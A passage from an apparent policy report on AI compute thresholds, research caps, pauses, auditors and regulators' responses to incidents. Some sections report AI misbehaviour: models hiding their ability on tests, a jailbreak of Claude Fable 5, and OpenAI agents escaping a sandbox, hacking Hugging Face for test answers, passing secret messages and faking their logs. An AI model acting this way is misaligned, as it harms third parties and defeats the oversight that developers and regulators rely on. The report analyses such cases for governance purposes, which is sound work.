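More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If efficiency grew steadily threefold a year while K grew fivefold, β must be log 5 / log 3, or about 1.46. If K is then frozen, efficiency grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.2-fold in the third. Over the three years it grows 3.3-fold instead of 27-fold, and effective compute grows at about 15% of its former pace. The model treats compute as the only input to research. If AI systems took over more of the researchers' work and chose better experiments, efficiency growth would slow more gradually.

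A developer held at a fixed scale would also miss some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found increase with compute. McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models is little evidence against this, because the count for one model leaves out the experiments that led to it. The 41% figure is therefore probably too high for a cap on all research compute, and may be too low for a cap on training runs alone.

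### A sudden jump when the cap ends

Critics argue that hardware and ideas would accumulate under a cap and that developers would use them all at once when it ended. Researchers call this accumulation an overhang. Suppose a cap freezes training runs for three years while companies keep buying chips and their total compute grows fivefold a year. When the cap ends, a developer can train with 125 times as much compute as the day before. At the old pace, with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, that increase would have taken about 1.8 years, and it would now arrive in a single training run. Effective compute would reach the same level as it would have without a cap, but people would have had much less time to adjust to the last part of the increase.

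Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, supports restrictions but describes a version of this argument about money. For a while, developers can enlarge their training runs by spending more. Once they are spending as much as they are willing to, further growth has to come from cheaper hardware. If they reach that point while models are still fairly weak, progress will be slower when models become dangerous. A cap leaves some of that money unspent and available for later.

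The size of the jump would depend on whether companies would keep buying chips they could not use for training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways AI progress feeds on itself. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and may produce useful data. A cap would weaken all of these effects. If total compute only doubled each year, the jump after three years would be eightfold, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts also notes an effect in the other direction. Frightening new abilities may turn the public against AI, and a cap could postpone that reaction.

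Plans that require companies to use most of their compute to serve customers are more exposed to this problem. Companies could keep earning money and buying chips, then move most of those chips back to training as soon as the rule ended. AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which might last for decades, and much less for a domestic slowdown of about a year. Its scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, includes an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". As the name suggests, each country would expect to lose its chips if the agreement broke down, so neither could count on using them to race ahead.

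A government could also raise the limit in steps, which would spread the jump over several years, but only if it still controls the timing. If an agreement collapses because one country has secretly broken it, the others will have little reason to move slowly. Partly for this reason, *AI breakout time* argues that limits on chips or training runs are a poor way to define a pause. It proposes defining a pause by how long a skilled team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI.

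Even a cap that ends in a jump could be worthwhile if researchers learned enough in the meantime. Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He considers current models far more informative, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The overhang argument is therefore stronger against a cap imposed too early, when researchers learn little from the delay and chips have more time to accumulate.

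### Why some plans also restrict research and chips

The MIRI draft adds a ban on research to its 16-chip limit because more efficient methods would otherwise weaken the limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so they would need 2,500 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after about seven years the same chips could do the equivalent training in one year. A chip limit can stay effective for decades only if methods stop improving or the limit keeps falling, and 16 chips is already low enough to affect universities and small companies.

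A group of more than two dozen researchers proposed a different restriction in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, their "hardwired pause" would stop manufacturers from making chips that can train new frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. Some of these chips would have a particular model built into their circuits. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of the group, says that countries would phase out the older chips once enough new ones were available. This deals with the hardware overhang, since few chips capable of training would be left when the pause ended, but ideas could still accumulate.

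The group thinks countries could enforce such a pause because so few companies can supply the industry. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. The group concedes that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on one computer, but it estimates that a model well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That estimate depends on current methods, so Mint ties the length of the pause partly to how fast training efficiency improves.

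One drawback of restricting research is that somebody must decide which research counts. AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety work from capabilities work, because many projects are both and the company knows more about them than the regulator does. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That closes a loophole, but it means some safety research has to share the same 15% with training. In the longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that companies could "Goodhart" their compute reports without deliberate deception, for example by misclassifying capabilities work or leaving out compute they use elsewhere.

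Limiting other inputs to AI research still requires monitoring chips. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which restricts labour instead of compute. A company could offset such a move by having AI agents do more of the research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research inputs requires audited compute reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

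Many critics fear that a cap on American companies would let China take the lead. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that becomes more useful as AI systems do more of the research. He also warns that this could fail if China pools its compute while American companies remain divided, or if export controls break down. The history of the A800 and of rented computing makes a breakdown of export controls plausible.

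On these estimates, the United States has room for a slowdown of about a year on its own, but a ten-year pause would need China's agreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the concentrated supply of chips as a significant source of leverage, but expresses less optimism about international restraint than about domestic regulation.

A long cap would also delay any benefits of more capable models. *Keep The Future Human* argues that specialised tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, in which case capping the largest systems would sacrifice little. Amodei expects much more from continued progress and believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The hardwired pause would preserve the benefits of existing models, and its designers suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still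 use chips capable of training. These preserves would recover some of the lost research, but countries would have to monitor the chips that the pause was meant to remove.

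## Making a threshold harder to get around

A developer that wants to avoid a threshold will look for the easiest way to lower its measured value. The threshold's designer can make avoidance harder by combining measures, covering whole companies, giving officials discretion or having someone other than the developer run the tests. Each remedy has drawbacks, usually more false alarms, more work for inspectors or more uncertainty for honest developers.

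### Combining measures

Suppose a regulator has two tests for the same dangerous ability. Each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent and the regulator acts when either test flags a model, it misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of harmless ones. The last column of the table applies these rates to the 196 harmless models in the earlier example.

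| The regulator acts when | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | False alarms among 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test flags the model | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| Either of two tests does | 4% | 19% | 37 |
| Both of two tests do | 36% | 1% | 2 |
| At least two of three tests do | 10% | 3% | 5 |

Requiring two of three tests is better than relying on one test in both respects, but the regulator has to pay for three tests.

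These gains shrink if one cause lowers every score. Suppose 15% of dangerous models recognise tests and hold back on all of them, and each test still misses 20% of dangerous models overall. About 15.3% then get past both tests, and adding a third test only reduces this to 15.0%. In the worst case, every dangerous model that gets past one test also gets past the other, so acting when either test flags a model still misses 20%. The second test may still add false alarms, because harmless models can fail different tests for unrelated reasons.

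A regulator should therefore combine measures that fail for different reasons. Weak elicitation lowers a model's test scores without changing its compute count, while a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI suggests supplementing compute with automated benchmarks and testing by experts. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also see some use in partly redundant measures, such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data. These are more useful for checking whether a developer has reported its compute honestly than for catching gains in efficiency, because training compute is roughly six times the product of the two, so a more efficient method that lowers compute must lower at least one of them too.

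A law is harder to avoid if it applies when a model exceeds either of two limits, because the developer then has to lower both measures. If the law applies only when a model exceeds both limits, the developer can avoid it by lowering whichever measure is easier to lower, as Nvidia did under the American chip rule of 2022.

While drafting SB 1047, which was later vetoed, California's legislators switched from covering models that met either of two conditions to covering only models that met both of two conditions. According to Bullock and colleagues, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model likely to perform as well as such models did in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140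 million, so the cost condition would have made little difference at first. But if the price had fallen below about $1.43, some models above the compute threshold would no longer have been covered. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

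To stay below this law's threshold, a company would have to give up research, which would harm it much more than testing its models carelessly. Training a model more efficiently or getting a low test score would not exempt it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the threshold to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models.

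They describe several risks that a rule for individual models can overlook. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method from a company with poor security. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each used little compute. A company might also own a capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker model that knows a lot about them, and the two could be more dangerous together than either alone. Under a company-level rule, the developer would report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

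A company could try to stay under a threshold by splitting its research budget between several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, as banking regulators do when they look at whether firms are under common control. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so an artificial split would probably be obvious. A large technology company might find it easier to book some of its AI research as ordinary product engineering, and an inspector would have to understand the work to notice.

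The more serious objection is that small companies may build dangerous models too. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's main training run for V3 cost about $5.3 million. A developer could pay for a hundred such runs with about half of the $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread this widely. They suggest investing heavily in making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack.

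They also consider a mixed rule, under which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a company's activities under the law. If Anthropic trained one model above that line in 2026, this rule would also have covered the many Claude models that McCandlish put below the line. It would not cover a company whose models all stayed below the line.

### Split and relabelled training runs

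A developer could train a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, train it further with another 0.9 × 10^26, and give the result a new name. If the law counts each stage separately, neither exceeds 10^26, although the final model took 1.8 × 10^26 to train. A rule can prevent this by counting all the compute that contributed to a model, whatever each stage is called. The final version of SB 1047 had a narrower rule, under which a fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted as covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

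Adding up all the compute also creates problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the same work twice if a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Suppose a run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP crashes after three-quarters of the work and resumes from the halfway point. The chips repeat a quarter of the run and perform 11.25 × 10^25 operations in total. The model is no more capable than it would have been without the crash, but counting the repeated work puts it above the threshold. If the rule excludes failed work, a developer may be tempted to describe useful experiments as failures.

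It is even harder to decide what to do when an AI system helps to invent a better training method. If the system is above the threshold, a law could also cover any model trained with that method. But that model might help to invent the next method, and after a few generations the law would cover nearly every model, however small. If the law ignores such help, a developer could use a huge model to design an efficient successor that stays below the threshold.

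Tax authorities in many countries can disregard a transaction that serves mainly to avoid tax. An AI regulator could have a similar power over training runs, so it would not have to foresee every way to avoid a threshold. It would have to audit the developer's plans and messages to learn why the company split a run, which would give developers a reason to write less down. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt such audits would be worthwhile, because they could take up the time of companies and scarce government experts without making anyone safer. The audits are easier to justify if inspectors also use the records to check security and testing.

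### Designating models below the threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission impose the duties for systemic risk on a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to capture. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission could therefore impose the duties on an efficient model like V3, or on a small model distilled from a large one.

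Developers gain less by stopping just short of a threshold if officials can also designate models below it. Suppose the duties cost $10 million, and officials would designate 80% of the dangerous models just below the threshold but only 10% of the harmless ones. Staying below it would then save the developer of a dangerous model $2 million on average, and the developer of a harmless one $9 million. The power to designate is therefore most useful when officials can tell dangerous models from harmless ones. If they designate both equally often, it mostly adds uncertainty.

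To use this power, officials have to know that a model exists and roughly what it can do, but a model below the threshold doesn't trigger the duty to notify them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the scientists' alerts until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. Outside scientists can study a popular public model fairly easily, but they may know nothing about one that a company uses only internally.

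The developer has a limited way to object. Under the text published by the European Commission, it can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give new, objective and detailed reasons. A company can tolerate six months of extra reports and tests, but if designation stopped it from selling its main product, a mistaken decision could ruin it before the first reassessment.

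### Tests the developer cannot see

If a test is secret, developers can't train a model to answer its particular questions. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, introduces secret government tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified testing process (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It also required them to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.

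Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Thirty days may not be enough for slow trials with human experts, such as Anthropic's biology trials.

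A developer would also find it hard to contest the criteria. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. A developer that disagrees with the result may therefore be unable to see the questions, the cut-off or the reasons. OpenAI's engineers found hundreds of errors in two programming tests because they could read the questions. Classified tests may contain similar errors, and fewer people can look for them. A wrong result has fairly small consequences while the review is voluntary, but a developer would have a strong case against a compulsory halt based on evidence it couldn't examine.

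Developers can learn something about a secret test each time officials announce a result. If a developer can adjust a model's score and repeatedly ask whether it is over the cut-off, each answer can halve the range of possible cut-offs. Seven answers are enough to locate a cut-off on a 100-point scale to within one point. Officials could prevent this by limiting the number of requests or changing the test questions between them.

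A regulator could publish the abilities it tests, its scoring method and some questions it no longer uses, while keeping the current questions secret. Outside experts with security clearance could check the secret questions for errors. This would give developers some protection against a bad test without giving them the answers, but the regulator would have to keep paying specialists to write new questions. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested, even on unfamiliar questions, and scoring below its ability.

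### Requiring developers to show that a system is safe

Regulators can put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain requires safety cases for offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might argue that its model is safe to release because filters block requests for help with weapons and monitors catch attackers who get past the filters. If the developer left either safeguard untested, its safety case would be weaker.

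Reviewers still have to check how the parts of the argument fit together. Suppose the filters miss 1% of harmful requests and the monitors miss 10%. If the failures are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past both. If the monitors miss every request that the filters miss, the figure is 1%. A developer could report both failure rates accurately and still underestimate the combined rate by wrongly assuming that the failures are independent.

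A safety case can itself become a target. The developer needs the reviewers' approval, and writing a more convincing argument may be cheaper than making the system safer. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept an unsafe system's case 10% of the time, and the developer can submit five versions to different reviewers. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

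Reviewers can reduce this by keeping a record of earlier versions and asking whether the developer has changed the system or only the wording.

Britain's Ministry of Defence had this problem with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. The ministry and its contractors completed a safety case for the fleet in 2005. The next year, a fire destroyed a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The work had become a paperwork exercise, and it missed design flaws that a careful analysis could have found.

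A safety case is harder to game than a single score, but only if the reviewers look for reasons to reject it. A regulator could pay a second team to write the best argument against release. It could also require the developer to say in advance which events would prove the case wrong, such as a user getting past all the safeguards, and to stop relying on the case if one occurs. Reviewing a safety case this way takes more time and expertise than comparing a number with a threshold, so it suits a few powerful models better than hundreds of ordinary ones.

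### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Haddon-Cave also criticised the work of the independent adviser that had supported the Nimrod safety case. AI auditors have a commercial reason to be lenient because a developer can decide not to hire them again. METR's Rif Saurous told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

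A large experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much auditors' incentives can affect what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work. They later added bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show the effect of random assignment alone.

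In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, brought forward laws that create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them. In November his expert panel recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would no longer choose their own. Licensing alone would leave auditors dependent on the companies that hire them, and the state would rarely revoke a licence unless it had a way to discover bad work. Having the state assign auditors would address the conflict of interest more directly, especially if the state also set the fees and rechecked some of the results.

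Pollution is easier to audit than AI, since a second inspector can measure the same chimney with standard equipment. Few people can test an advanced model properly, so officials who assign auditors at random may send a team without the right skills. Many of these experts also move between AI companies and the organisations that advise on regulating them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and that Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but they suggest auditors may need a waiting period before joining companies they have assessed.

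### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a leading AI model off the market without a published threshold for doing so. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

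Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

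If Anthropic is right that attackers could already get the same help from models that remained on sale, the suspension was a false alarm. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions an alleged link to China and says the reasons for the reversal remain unclear. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced the suspension, but outsiders can't easily rule it out without published criteria.

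The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic accepted conditions and trained a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless programming requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. The outcome gave other developers little idea of what would get their own models suspended.

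Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably score low for added ability. But that score depends on which other models are available. If every company releases a more dangerous model, the same jailbreak will score lower, even though attackers can do more harm. The scale therefore needs a fixed measure of harm, and someone other than the companies should have the final say on it.

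### Predictable rules and adaptable judgement

The jailbreak would not have triggered any compute threshold, because it did not change the model's training compute. It might not have triggered a capability threshold either, since the issue was whether the safeguards worked. Officials who can use their own judgement can respond to such surprises within days. Their discretion also makes avoidance harder, because a developer can't aim just below a line it doesn't know.

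Honest developers don't know where the threshold is either. Anthropic had given the government early access to Fable 5 and its safeguards, and still lost its main product three days after release. One customer, the legal technology firm Legion, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access to the models, according to Mondaq. Companies may respond to this uncertainty by testing more carefully, but they may also put their effort into staying on good terms with officials.

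A power to stop a model needs much tighter limits than a power to order reports or tests, because a needless halt does far more harm than a needless report. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, with the suspension expiring after two weeks unless they give written reasons and show how the model adds to the danger from models already available. A judge with security clearance could examine any secret evidence.

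Lawfare describes another arrangement, in which all frontier developers would have to join a self-regulatory organisation whose rules have the force of law. Companies could appeal against the organisation's decisions to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. The members would know the technology well enough to change the rules quickly, but they would also have an interest in keeping them weak, so the arrangement's success would depend heavily on how closely the agency supervised them.

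## Checking and revising a threshold once it is in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. A threshold can thus fail in its first year, and the people who revise it need to know which part failed.

### The two lines in California's law

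SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. This duty applies only if the incident involves a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and is one of four kinds. The table summarises the four kinds, based on the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and compares them with the July attack.

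| Kind of incident | Condition | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) | Death or bodily injury | No reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing reported on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No reported injuries |
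| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack, with their usual filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

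At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He could have meant either the compute threshold or the definition of an incident. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests the attack fell outside the definition. KQED gives the same explanation. McCandlish of Anthropic says the attack was not reportable because of the compute threshold, and that the state reached the same conclusion in its own review.

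The text of the law gives more support to the first explanation. The attack caused no deaths, injuries or enormous damage, so it could not have met the first three definitions, however much compute OpenAI had used. The fourth doesn't require injury, and METR's investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that exclusion applies only to the fourth definition and only to tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. Officials could therefore have found the attack reportable if they thought the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

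McCandlish would also be right if OpenAI had trained the models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which outsiders can't easily check. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models, so in that case it would not have required a report even if the agents had killed someone. Even with a lower compute threshold, the attack would not have been clearly reportable unless California had also included incidents in which a model breaks into outside systems without injuring anyone.

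The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents before passing the bill. They excluded models below the compute threshold and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stronger rules. The changes made the law less useful for this purpose, which is one of its main ones, because an attack that injures nobody can still provide a lot of evidence.

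### What California proposes to change

According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but by late August was asking the state to strengthen it. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

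The state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November. The report recommends widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The shorter deadline will help only if developers recognise incidents promptly. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the attack. If the 48 hours begin when a developer discovers an incident, a company can gain time by delaying the decision about whether strange behaviour counts as one. A deadline that starts with the first internal alert would be harder to postpone.

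The report's proposals would also extend the law to more stages of a model's life, requiring major developers to meet state standards and undergo independent testing during training as well as at release. Developers would have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that use. The governor's announcement, which Random Lengths News published, gives no new figure to replace 10^26.

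State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself. It would probably not have applied to the July attack, because Hugging Face had ended the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

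None of this is law. The legislature, which was due to return on 7 December, would have to pass it. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

### Signs that a threshold has failed

California learned about its reporting gap from an attack that Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed. A regulator can look for earlier signs of such gaps, although each sign has innocent explanations.

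| Sign | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models bunch below the line | Models just below compared with just above, and when developers changed their plans | Few models, similar budgets |
| Uncovered systems cause serious incidents | Their share of all known serious incidents | Their developers have no duty to report |
| Nearly every new model crosses the line | The share that cross, and how many of those fail a capability test | More models may really be dangerous |
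| Safety scores rise but incidents don't fall | Incidents per million tasks, with a fixed definition | Better detection, heavier use |

Suppose ten models fall between half the threshold and twice the threshold, and chance alone is equally likely to put each one on either side. Eight or more will then fall below the threshold about 5% of the time. Seven would be weak evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold. A regulator may wait years for ten such models, and it also has to know about those below the threshold, which developers usually don't have to report. Requiring developers to file a one-page notice for each model at or above half the threshold would let the regulator count them, but some developers might then aim for just under half.

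Incident counts have a similar gap. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Under the present definitions, the summary for a year like 2026 could contain no incidents. Mission Local lists other incidents that the law did not cover: break-ins by Anthropic and Meta systems, and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents in May. To find what its count misses, the state would need to compare it with incidents in press reports, court records and reports from victims.

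Kumar and Manning's forecast is still the best available for judging whether too many models cross a threshold. Its 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and that total would have to grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 each year to reach the forecast range for that threshold.

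The count above 10^26 is less certain. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded that threshold. If "a few" means five, the total must roughly double every year to reach even 45. McCandlish's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models suggests that the forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Sacks's claim that leading models use 10^27 suggests the opposite, but neither man has published a count.

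A rise in the number of flagged models doesn't by itself mean that the filter has failed. In the earlier example with 200 models, the filter flagged 20, of which 3 were dangerous. If it later flagged 150 and still only 3 were dangerous, the share would have dropped from 15% to 2%, and the regulator would have good reason to raise the threshold. If 22 of the 150 were dangerous, the share would still be about 15%, so the filter would be working as well as before and the regulator would need more staff.

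The last sign suggests that developers are improving their scores without becoming much safer. For example, less than three weeks after OpenAI reported much better safety scores for Astra, another of its models got out onto the internet during training. One incident can't establish a trend, and the regulator has to allow for growing use. If incidents stay at ten a quarter while companies give their agents five times as many tasks, the rate per task falls by 80%, but the victims are no better off. California's plan to widen its definition will also raise the count immediately. The state could publish figures under both definitions for a few years so that readers can tell how much of any change is due to the new definition.

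### Who can change the number, and how fast

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The European Parliament and the member states' Council each have three months to object and can extend that by another three, so a change can take effect within months of the Commission's decision.

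By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, among other concessions.

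Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve", and the California Governor's Office (2025) listed the yearly review among its main features. But the three definitions under review only determine which models and companies the law covers. The department has no duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which probably excluded the Hugging Face attack. The state examined that definition because the governor ordered a separate study after the attack. A review clause should cover every line in the rule, including those nobody expects to cause trouble.

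The law also requires the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. All three criteria favour compute over capability tests, so the department could find that compute no longer identifies the frontier and still have trouble recommending another measure.

Reviewing a threshold once a year may be too slow. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI systems could start doing nearly all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027, and he wants limits in place within three to nine months. His forecast is one of the shorter ones, but even a much longer one would leave time for only a few rounds of review and legislation.

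An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a threshold, so an outdated number can't stay in place through neglect. But it also lets opponents end the rule just by blocking a replacement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what happens if they fail to agree. For example, the threshold could stay in force at a stricter value, which would give the companies with the most to lose from the rule a reason to negotiate.

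### A line that falls as methods improve

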